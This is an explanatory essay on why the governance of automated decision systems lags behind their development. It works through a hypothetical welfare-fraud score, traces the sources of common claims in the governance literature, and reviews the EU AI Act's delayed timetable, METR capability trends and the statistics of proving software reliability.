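# Why governance of automated decision systems lags behind the tools that build them, and why principles need evidence to become controls

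## Automated decision systems and three claims about their governance

An automated decision system is software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people, together with the data and procedures around it. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to filter résumés, hospitals to sort patients by risk, and public agencies to decide who gets a benefit or is inspected. Governance here means the laws, reviews and internal checks intended to keep those decisions lawful and correct.

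Writers often make three claims about the governance of automated decision systems. The first is that the tools for building these systems have outpaced the methods for showing that the systems are reliable. The second is that oversight designed for human decision-makers often fails when a machine makes the decisions. The third is that principles such as fairness have little force without evidence of how systems behave. All three are plausible, but the works usually cited for them mostly offer arguments rather than measurements.

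### From a fixed rule to an agent

The simplest automated decision system is a fixed rule, such as refusing anyone whose income exceeds a limit. A programmer writes the rule and anyone can read it. Other systems use a machine-learned score. A learning algorithm searches thousands of past cases for patterns and produces a model, in effect a long formula that turns the facts of a new case into a number. The most complex systems are agents built on language models, which can hold a conversation, look things up and choose their next step. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a benchmark for agents that question a person to work out which of several overlapping social benefits that person can claim.

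Public agencies already use language models to support decisions about benefits. Code for America, a US nonprofit, built a tool with the AI company Anthropic for staff who handle SNAP, the federal food benefit. According to GovExec (2026), a caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income affects the benefit and get a plain-language answer with sources and suggested next steps, but the caseworker still decides eligibility. Some states want AI to do more than advise caseworkers. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes plans in Florida for an AI system that checks SNAP eligibility, and quotes advocates who see little evidence of safeguards.

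In many automated decision systems, a person still signs off on the decision, so it matters whether the rules cover tools that only advise. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers partial automation, including any score or summary that an officer sees before deciding. It excludes a system that only applies an age limit written into a regulation, because the test is whether the software assists or replaces human judgment. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a statute whose main duties start in January 2027, also defines the technology to include scores and rankings that only "guide, or assist" a decision about an individual.

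### A welfare-fraud score, from data to letter

A hypothetical benefits office pays housing support to 100,000 claimants, 2,000 of whom are committing fraud. The office can investigate only 5,000 claims a year, so it buys a fraud-scoring system.

The vendor trains a model on ten years of closed investigations, each marked "fraud" or "no fraud". Investigators chose those cases by following tips and hunches, so the data describe the people the office used to suspect. The model gives every claimant a score between 0 and 1. A manager sets the threshold for a flag at 0.7 because that yields about 5,000 flags, as many as the staff can handle.

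A caseworker then opens each flagged file and either clears it or suspends the payment. This step is human oversight, in which a person can review, change or stop a system's decisions. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. The file may show that the "undeclared income" was a single insurance payout, but a caseworker with forty flagged files to review by five o'clock may suspend the payment anyway. The letter telling the claimant that support has stopped pending review does not mention a score.

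An investigator closes the case eight months later, and the office finally has the ground truth, the real outcome that shows whether the decision was right. By then the model may have been affected by drift, a change after deployment in the cases a system receives or in how their features relate to outcomes. For example, if more tenants take up irregular work, an uneven income no longer indicates much.

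Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 flagged claimants committed fraud and that the score missed the other 1,000 fraudsters. The score then sorted 95,000 of 100,000 people correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though four out of five flagged claimants had not committed fraud. A system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

A real office would not have all of these figures because its investigators look only at flagged claims. It would eventually learn about the 4,000, but not about the fraud it missed unless it also investigated a random sample of unflagged claimants. Each stage can be checked if somebody keeps the record.

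| Stage | What someone could check | Record needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Which past cases the model learned from, and how investigators chose them | Description of the training data, with counts by group |
| Model | How often the score is wrong on cases outside the training data | Test results, overall and by group |
| Threshold | Who set it, for what reason, and how many people it flags | Dated decision and flag counts |
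| Caseworker | How often staff overrule a flag, and whether they are right to | Log of reviews with reasons and time spent |
| Letter | Whether it gives the real reason and a way to appeal | Copies of letters, appeal results |
| Outcome | How many flagged and unflagged claimants had committed fraud | Investigation findings, including a random sample |

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of a system, or of the organisation using it, against a stated standard. An outside auditor can complete only the parts for which the organisation has records and is willing to hand them over.

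### Principle, requirement, control, evidence

"The system must be fair" is a principle, a general statement of what a system ought to respect. Nobody can tell from it whether the benefits office complies. The office needs a requirement to check that, meaning a statement specific enough that the system could fail it.

One candidate is the impact ratio from US employment practice, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Suppose 20,000 of the claimants were born abroad and 80,000 were not, and the score flags 1,800 (9%) of those born abroad and 3,200 (4%) of the others. If "selected" means not being flagged, the selection rates are 91% and 96%, the ratio is about 0.95, and the system passes easily.

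A different requirement is that honest claimants should run a similar risk of being wrongly flagged wherever they were born. If 2% of each group commits fraud and the score catches half of it in both groups, the system wrongly flags 1,600 of 19,600 honest claimants born abroad, or 8.2%, and 2,400 of the 78,400 other honest claimants, or 3.1%. The risk is more than two and a half times as high for those born abroad, so the same system, with the same flags, fails this requirement badly. Whoever writes the requirement therefore decides much of what "fair" means.

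A control is the check or restriction that enforces the requirement. The office might compare the two wrongful-flag rates every month and stop issuing flags when one exceeds the other by a quarter. To be a verifiable control, its operation and result must be something that a person other than the system's owner can confirm from evidence. A log showing twelve monthly passes confirms that the check ran. It does not confirm that the check works, since a check that could never fail would leave the same log. An outsider would have to feed it data with a known disparity and see whether the flags stop. (This particular control has a further problem, which is that investigations take eight months, so a monthly comparison would always be judging old decisions.)

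*Audit-as-Code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) identifies turning qualitative requirements into verifiable controls as the main difficulty of AI governance. Similarly, *Policy-as-Code for AI* (2026), from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), distinguishes having a policy from being able to prove that controls operate at the point of use. Colorado's statute lets people request human review after an adverse decision and requires developers and users of covered systems to keep compliance records for at least three years. These records could show that reviews took place, but determining whether the reviews corrected any errors would require a comparison with ground truth.

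### Where the claims come from

The claim about tooling, meaning the software, models and services people use to build and deploy these systems, has a short, traceable history. In *Ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making systems*, Mökander and Axente (2021) wrote that the building tools "have generally outpaced the growth and adoption of methods" for understanding whether such systems are reliable. They cited two earlier works for this sentence. Their own subject was ethics-based auditing, which checks systems against stated principles.

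The wording comes from one of these, Schulam and Saria's *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019), which makes almost exactly the same claim about machine learning systems in its introduction. The claim follows a description of software that lets a programmer train a model with little extra effort. It has no citation, count or dates. It is the impression of two researchers who knew the field, and they use it to motivate a paper about something else.

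That paper does bear on reliability assessment, which establishes how often, for whom and under what conditions a system errs. Schulam and Saria point out that a low average error on test data gives no assurance once the incoming cases change, and can hide large errors on particular kinds of input. They offer a method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), for auditing an already trained model's individual predictions.

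RUE estimates how far a prediction would have moved if the model had learned from a slightly different sample. The direct way to find out is the bootstrap: draw new data sets from the old one with replacement, retrain on each, and look at the spread of the predictions. RUE replaces the retraining with an approximation:

θ* ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹L(w − w₀)

θ̂ stands for the model's fitted parameters and θ* for the parameters that a resample would have given. The vector w counts how often each training case appears in the resample, and w₀ is a vector of ones. L measures how strongly each case influences the parameters, and H measures how firmly the data as a whole constrain them. Repeating the calculation for many resamples gives a spread of predictions for each new case. The spread tends to be wide where the model did badly on similar training cases or had few of them to learn from.

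Schulam and Saria tested whether a wide spread identifies predictions that miss by more than a set tolerance. They used eight standard data sets, and RUE beat three other methods applied after training on most of them. No method did much better than guessing on the power plant data. The other data sets cover subjects such as house prices, concrete, red wine and yachts, and none involves a decision about a person. In the benefits office, RUE could pick out a claimant whose circumstances resemble few past cases. It could not show that investigators had spent ten years suspecting the wrong people, because every resample draws on the same records.

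The paper adds a method for assessing reliability and reviews others going back to the early 1990s. It does not measure how fast such methods have grown or how many organisations use them.

The other citation fits less well. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) describe law lagging behind technology, with accountability mechanisms and legal standards that "have not kept pace". They are close to optimistic about testing, arguing that computer scientists can and do verify software, and that designers could build systems that leave proof for later reviewers. If they are right, organisations are neglecting methods that already exist, which is a different problem from a shortage of methods.

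Kroll and colleagues are a better source for the claim about oversight. They write that the tools of policymakers, legislators and courts "often fail when applied to computers", and ask how anyone would judge the intent of a piece of software. They support this with legal argument and earlier scholarship, including Danielle Citron's 2008 account of systemic errors in automated benefit decisions. Such cases show that oversight can fail, but not that it often does.

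Mökander and Axente suggest why delegation might have this effect. Norms that people used to interpret case by case are now built into the system, which leaves less room for ethical deliberation. A caseworker could once excuse a late form because the claimant was in hospital. If lateness raises the fraud score, the model may count it against every claimant with the same recorded data, and the person who chose to include lateness as a feature never meets a claimant. Their argument concerns self-learning systems that run with little or no human intervention, a much narrower class than the Canadian or Colorado definitions cover, so it does not necessarily apply to a fixed rule or to a score that a caseworker reviews.

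*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) makes all three claims in a study of fraud detection and similar fields, where outcomes arrive days to months after the decision. Solozobov cites Mökander's work for the claims about tooling and oversight, and credits a 2022 article by Nwaodike for the claim that ethical frameworks lack "operational force when not tied to empirical assessment". The paper's experiment concerns a score for how evidence decays while outcomes are outstanding, and does not test any of the three claims. One of the claims began as an aside in 2019, and two later papers repeated it without adding any measurements to support it.

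### What would count for or against each claim

The claims may still be true, but the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere, and each claim needs a different kind.

"Outpaced" compares two rates of change, so data from a single point in time cannot settle the claim about tooling. The claim would be stronger if the number of systems in use rose each year while the share with a published error rate fell, or if the time between buying a system and first testing it properly grew longer. Evidence that assessment was keeping up would weaken it. A wide but steady gap would be worrying, but it would not be a lag. The newest tools do get some testing. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which covers help with SNAP, the best language model scored about 77% in October 2026. That average does not show which claimants would get wrong answers.

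Testing the claim about oversight requires a comparison with human decisions, because people also make mistakes, many of which their supervisors miss. The claim would be supported if reviewers catch fewer errors when a recommendation comes from a machine than when the same recommendation comes from a colleague, or if appeals that used to work stop working after automation. If reviewers do equally well in both cases, that would count against it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes that judgment to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. A staff shortage would also weaken the review of human decisions, so this kind of failure is little evidence either way about delegation itself.

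The claim that principles need evidence to become controls would be supported if organisations adopted a fairness policy and then decided exactly as before until someone measured the results. It would be wrong if the policy alone changed what they built or whom they refused. It would also be weaker, at least as practical advice, if organisations received clear evidence of harm and carried on. Evidence may be necessary for a principle to have force without being sufficient, since the benefits office could publish its figures of 8.2% and 3.1% every year and never change the threshold.

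Public records can supply dates and counts for the comparison of rates, and statistical and legal theory can show which gaps are inherent in the problem. Experiments isolate the effect of a machine's advice on a reviewer, while field measurements and studies of audits show what happens outside the laboratory. Surveys and interviews record what organisations know about their own systems. Official inquiries reconstruct single failures in detail, usually years later.

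## Public records: how fast use, assessment and rules have moved

Testing the claim about tooling requires dates for both the tools and their assessment. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how fast the newest tools are improving. One of the fullest official records on assessment comes from the European Union, which began trying to write testable duties for high-risk AI systems in 2021. Those duties will not take full effect before August 2028.

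### How fast the tools are improving

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the slower pace from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, or just under fourfold growth.

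METR calls its measure the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt each task, and the average of their successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the length at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, and has nothing to do with how long the model works on them. Nor does it mean a coin toss on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the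 rest.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. The horizon therefore describes general-purpose agents that write and run code. A credit or welfare-fraud scoring system is different because it handles each case in a fraction of a second, and what matters is how often it is wrong and for whom. A system that got only half its benefit decisions right would be useless. METR says it does not publish horizons at 99% reliability because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Decisions about people need roughly that level of reliability, so the published figures are least informative at the level a benefits office needs.

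There is no simple way to convert a software horizon into one for casework. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Real work can also differ sharply from a benchmark in the same domain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

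The trend is still somewhat relevant to automated decision systems, because building a fraud score involves machine-learning engineering. If agents can do more of that work, a vendor can presumably build a score with less labour, but the trend doesn't show how many agencies would buy it.

The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult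 for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Measuring the newest models has become difficult and expensive. Cotra cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Longer tasks help, but people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

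METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In this trial, models that are rapidly getting better at building software did not bring their evaluators any closer to testing it. This supports the claim about tooling, but only for general-purpose models. The methods for testing a fraud score are much older and don't involve 66-hour tasks.

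### The EU's timetable for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, and some systems that control access to public services. These are largely the automated decision systems that writers on governance worry about.

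The chronology below draws on three sources. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) is a running timeline, last updated in October 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is the law that changed the dates, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives its publication date.

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
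| 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | European Parliament Research |
| May 2023 | Commission requests technical standards for high-risk systems, due April 2025 | European Parliament Research |
| 12 July 2024 | Official Journal publishes the final Act, which enters into force on 1 August | European Parliament Research; European Parliament and Council |
| April 2025 | Standards bodies miss the deadline | European Parliament Research |
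| August 2025 | Standards bodies miss an extended deadline, set in June | European Parliament Research |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the Omnibus, which postpones the high-risk duties | European Parliament and Council |
| 24 July 2026 | Official Journal publishes the Omnibus | Official Journal of the European Union |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for high-risk duties in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits | European Parliament and Council |
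| October 2026 | First harmonised standard appears, on quality management | European Parliament Research |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for those duties | European Parliament and Council |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI in regulated products | European Parliament and Council |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | European Parliament and Council |

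The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, the third day after publication and six days before the duties would have begun. It postponed the duties for hiring, credit and benefits by 16 months. The main duties in Colorado's statute will now apply about 11 months before the European ones. METR's trend is a poor comparison for this delay because a CV filter does not improve at the pace of a coding agent. If the trend continued, time horizons would grow about twentyfold over the 16 months.

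The missing standards are more relevant. Under the Act, authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the corresponding legal duty. Without one, a provider has to decide for itself what counts as, say, adequate accuracy in a fraud score, and an inspector may later disagree. Standards are therefore the EU's main way of turning a general duty into a test that a system could fail. More than three years after the request, only one has been published, and the others are still in development. The published standard covers how a provider organises its work and does not by itself settle how many honest claimants a fraud score may wrongly flag.

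Parliament and the Council cite delayed standards, missing guidance and the late creation of national authorities as reasons for the postponement, and argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. They thus officially admit that the means of checking compliance were not ready when the duties were due. It is less clear whether the underlying test methods were missing too. A standards committee can run late because nobody knows how to test something or because its members cannot agree which known test to require, and a missed deadline does not show which of these happened. If Kroll and colleagues are right that computer scientists can already verify a good deal of software, disagreement and slow administration may explain much of the delay.

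The EU has moved faster on some AI rules than on others. Eight bans, including one on social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists what began on the original date, including enforcement of those bans, duties to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. This ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the date of the Omnibus. European lawmakers can evidently act fast when they agree that a practice should stop, but they have taken far longer over rules that allow a practice and require somebody to show that it works properly.

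### Short deadlines in the United States

The US government has set much shorter deadlines for a different group of companies. Under a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026, leading AI developers are to have outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in December. The standards are due about four months after the signing, compared with a wait of more than three years in Europe.

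The two timetables are hard to compare because the accord is not legally binding and concerns the makers of advanced models, not the employers and agencies that use automated decision systems. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would audit against.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the administration had met an earlier deadline to finish a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, so outsiders could not judge whether it would find a faulty model. The EU missed its deadlines, but anyone can look up which standards are missing.

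### Counting the systems in use

Besides rules, the comparison covers how many systems are in use and how many of those somebody has assessed. The British, Dutch, Canadian and US governments all publish lists of algorithms or AI systems in their agencies, but the lists cover different things, so the national totals cannot meaningfully be added together or ranked. US inventories include AI uses of every sort, many of which involve no decision about a person, while Britain's transparency records concentrate on tools that influence decisions with a public effect or deal directly with the public.

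Even within one country, the total can mislead. Suppose a register grows in a year from 100 systems to 200, while the share with a completed risk assessment falls from 60% to 40%. The number of assessed systems rises from 60 to 80, but the number without an assessment triples from 40 to 120. This could mean that use outpaced assessment, or that the additional 100 systems had been running for years and their owners had only now reported them. In the second case, the register became more complete but use did not grow. To tell these apart, an outsider needs the date each system went into use, the date of its assessment, and an estimate of how many systems are missing from the register.

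Spending is a rougher measure of growth. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) reports that UK public spending on AI rose by more than 800% from 2018 to 2025, and puts the current total at about 1,500 contracts worth £3.35 billion. An 800% rise over seven years is about 37% a year, or a doubling roughly every 26 months. The group campaigns for tighter regulation, but it took these figures from a law firm and a procurement tracker. The figures support the view that governments are buying much more AI. They do not show how many of the contracts concern decisions about people, since a contract may cover an office chatbot or several scoring systems, and an agency that writes a fixed rule into its own software may need no contract at all. They also do not count assessments, so they cover only one side of the comparison between use and assessment.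 Use by private firms is even harder to count, and most of the evidence on it comes from company surveys.

The number of systems in use does not measure how much harm they do. In a register, the hypothetical benefits office's fraud score, which wrongly flags 4,000 people a year, would be one entry, just like a chatbot that gives out opening hours. A new system might even reduce harm, if the tips and hunches it replaced had led investigators to more innocent claimants. A completed risk assessment does not establish how much harm a system does either, because officials usually write it before the system has made any real decisions.

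### The Collingridge dilemma and the case for waiting

Rules can lag behind a technology without anyone having made a mistake. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that governments face with any new technology. Early on, they could change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, firms and agencies have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

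The AI Act has run into the difficulties of regulating both early and late. The Commission's 2021 proposal divided AI systems by the risk of their use. Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the type behind today's chatbots, which a law passed quickly in its original form would have lacked. The Omnibus reflects the expense of late change by generally exempting high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system by then can keep selling identical units without new certification.

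Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to correct, since nobody can predict their effects well. For the benefits office, this would mean a contract that lets the office switch the score off, and staff who still know how to choose cases without it. Open Rights Group warns that British departments' agreements risk locking them in to a few large US technology companies.

The objection that there was no gap, because existing law already covered automated decisions, has considerable merit. Discrimination law applies to a landlord or an employer whether or not a machine is involved. The EU's general data protection law has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing since 2018. In many countries, a claimant can appeal a wrongly suspended payment whether a score or an official's hunch prompted the suspension. Some of the tests are also old. US agencies adopted the four-fifths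 rule in 1978, and the impact ratio in New York City's hiring-audit law, passed decades later, comes from that rule.

The Commission says existing law gives some protection but not enough, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. In the hypothetical office, no claimant could learn from the letter that honest claimants born abroad are more likely to be wrongly flagged, and a right against discrimination is of limited use to someone who cannot see that comparison. The AI Act would require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The postponement therefore leaves existing rights in place but delays records that would help people use them.

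The other defence of a slow timetable is that waiting produces better rules. Without standards, each country might have interpreted the duties differently, one of the risks that Parliament and the Council cite. The Omnibus also made at least one change that should help assessment. Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

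Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gained time. She argues that the Act regulates too much and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, which is not the usual objection to a delay. Someone who wants stricter rules could still agree with her that a delay improves a law only if somebody uses the time to fix its problems.

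The benefit of waiting will depend on the standards that appear before December 2027. If they specify how to measure errors and for which groups, providers of new systems will have clear criteria to meet. Waiting works less well for systems already on sale, because every product that reaches the market before the deadline can stay there under the old terms. A benefits office that buys a fraud score in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to bring it into line. A private employer that buys a CV filter the same month would have no deadline unless the filter's design changes significantly.

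## Statistical theory: why a system takes longer to test than to build

Testing a fraud score would be slow even if Europe's standards bodies agreed on how to do it. To show that a system rarely makes mistakes, someone has to check many cases against the right answers, and making the software easier to build does not reduce the number of cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets each case wrong with the same probability p, and a mistake in one case makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. The chance of n correct decisions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A flawless test does not prove that p is zero, because a system that errs occasionally will often get through a short test. It does make high error rates implausible. The usual cut-off is the value of p at which the system would have had only a 5% chance of passing:

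(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent cases without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

An upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate therefore requires about 3,000 checked cases, all of them correct. A low overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small group, so a regulator might want the same bound for a group that makes up 2% of cases. A random sample would need about 150,000 cases to include 3,000 from that group.

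| Upper bound on the error rate | Error-free cases needed | Random cases needed for the same bound in a 2% group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.6% | 500 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,500,000 |

The hypothetical benefits office can investigate 5,000 claims a year. If it picked all of them at random, checking 150,000 would take 30 years, and a group that makes up 2% of its claimants has only 2,000 members. Finding a single error raises the number of cases needed for the 1-in-1,000 bound from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

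Real cases are seldom fully independent. If 3,000 claims come from the tenants of ten landlords, and each landlord fills in the rent form differently, the assessor learns more about those ten ways of filling in the form than about claimants in general. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the mathematics to tests that may be correlated.

It takes much less testing to show that a system is bad than to show that it is good. Four out of five claimants flagged by the office's score are honest, and a random sample of 400 flags would put that share between about 76% and 84%. A vendor can cite the rule of three to explain why it cannot yet prove an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but not to explain why it failed to notice one of 80%.

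### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers who build flight controls ran into this problem decades ago, and two papers from 1993 are still the classic statements of it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a typical requirement for such software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. If testers run n copies until they have seen r failures, replacing each copy that fails, the expected length of the test is

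D = μ × r/n

where μ is the average time to failure. Waiting for one failure with one copy would take more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

Fixing bugs during testing brings diminishing gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system whose programmers repaired it after each failure. At the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. At the 130th, after 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Running time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. This is probably because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs remove faults that would rarely have caused failures.

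Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no earlier opinion should conclude from a spell without failures. Their answer comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something an observer can hold beliefs about and revise. After a failure-free time t₀, the probability of lasting a further time t is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. On that evidence alone, a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing.

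Littlewood and Strigini did not expect better statistics to solve the problem, because the evidence is missing. Some of the gap between building tools and assessment methods would therefore exist however many methods researchers invented, and it widens whenever building gets faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they add that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing.

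Automated decision systems are in some ways easier to test than aircraft. A credit score is allowed to be wrong more than once in a billion cases, and a computer can run it on thousands of old applications in minutes. Butler and Finelli calculated how much such a speed-up shortens testing. Checking their requirement takes over a million years for a controller that handles ten inputs a second and is tested at the same pace, but 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second.

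They added that testers must find out whether each answer was correct, and for decisions about people this is usually the slow part. The computer scores a claim in a fraction of a second, but the investigator needs eight months to establish whether it was fraudulent. Archived cases come with answers, but in the benefits office those answers cover only people whom investigators already suspected. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about simulated testing, that when enough tests are easy to run, the main doubt may be whether the source of the correct answers is trustworthy.

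Adding a second check does not necessarily avoid all this testing, because both checks may fail on the same cases. If a score is wrong in 1 case in 100 and a caseworker misses 1 in 10 mistakes, multiplying the rates predicts that 1 case in 1,000 will slip through. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea using several versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

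Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another probably will too. The same presumably holds for a confusing benefit file. The caseworker's 1 in 10 may be an average over all the score's mistakes, easy and hard, or may come from a training exercise with clear-cut errors. An assessor who wants to rely on the combined figure of 1 in 1,000 has to measure it directly, which again takes thousands of cases.

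### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

Test results apply only to the version tested. A vendor who retrains a fraud score on newer data, or changes one of its inputs, has produced a system with no test record of its own. Most updates are probably improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no upper limit on the damage it might do. Someone has to run the software for another long period to become confident in the repair.

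Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much of the old evidence carries over. Let p be the old system's known error rate and c the assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse. The worst error rate the assessor should expect from the new system, before testing it, is

1 − (1 − p) × c

If the old score was wrong in 1 case in 1,000 and the assessor is 95% sure that the update did no harm, the chance that the updated score is wrong in a given case could be as high as about 5.1%, or fifty times the old rate. The figure is so high because it includes the worst possibility for the remaining 5%, that the new system gets every case wrong.

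Even a short test can lower that figure, because it would expose a system that is always wrong. Littlewood and colleagues also quote a formula from earlier work that takes error-free tests into account. Under that formula, 100 correct decisions from the new version lower the worst expected rate from 5.1% to about 0.12%, close to the old version's rate. An assessor who was only 50% sure of the update would get about 0.38% from the same test.

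Much therefore depends on whether the assessor's confidence has any basis. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the same rule is applied to a vendor's updates, an assessor needs to see 18 harmless ones in a row to be 95% confident that the next will be harmless. Few agencies could say how many of their vendor's past updates were harmless, because they would have had to test them.

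Frequent updates also leave less evidence about each version. If the office checked 5,000 random claims a year and the vendor released a new version every quarter, each version would get 1,250 checks. Even if those checks found no errors, the upper bound on that version's error rate would still be 0.24%.

### Late outcomes and three kinds of drift

Drift can make a system worse even without an update, and staff may not notice for a long time if ground truth arrives late. Solozobov calls the interval between a decision and its outcome the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they did not make. Loan defaults can take one to three years to appear, and some medical outcomes take longer. In the benefits office it lasts eight months, so if the vendor updates the score every six months, the office has no outcomes for the version it is using.

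Statisticians describe drift using X for the recorded features of a case, such as income and rent, and Y for the outcome, here fraud or no fraud. P(X) is the mix of incoming cases, P(Y) is the overall share of fraud, and P(Y|X) is the probability of fraud given particular features.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example in the benefits office | Visible without outcomes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
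| Covariate drift | P(X) | More students apply | Yes |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | Irregular income stops being a sign of fraud | No, if P(X) stays the same |
| Prior probability shift | P(Y) | Fraud becomes more common overall | Partly |

These kinds of change overlap. The overall share of fraud is the average, over incoming cases, of P(Y|X), the probability of fraud given a case's features. It can change only if the mix of cases changes, that probability changes for some cases, or both.

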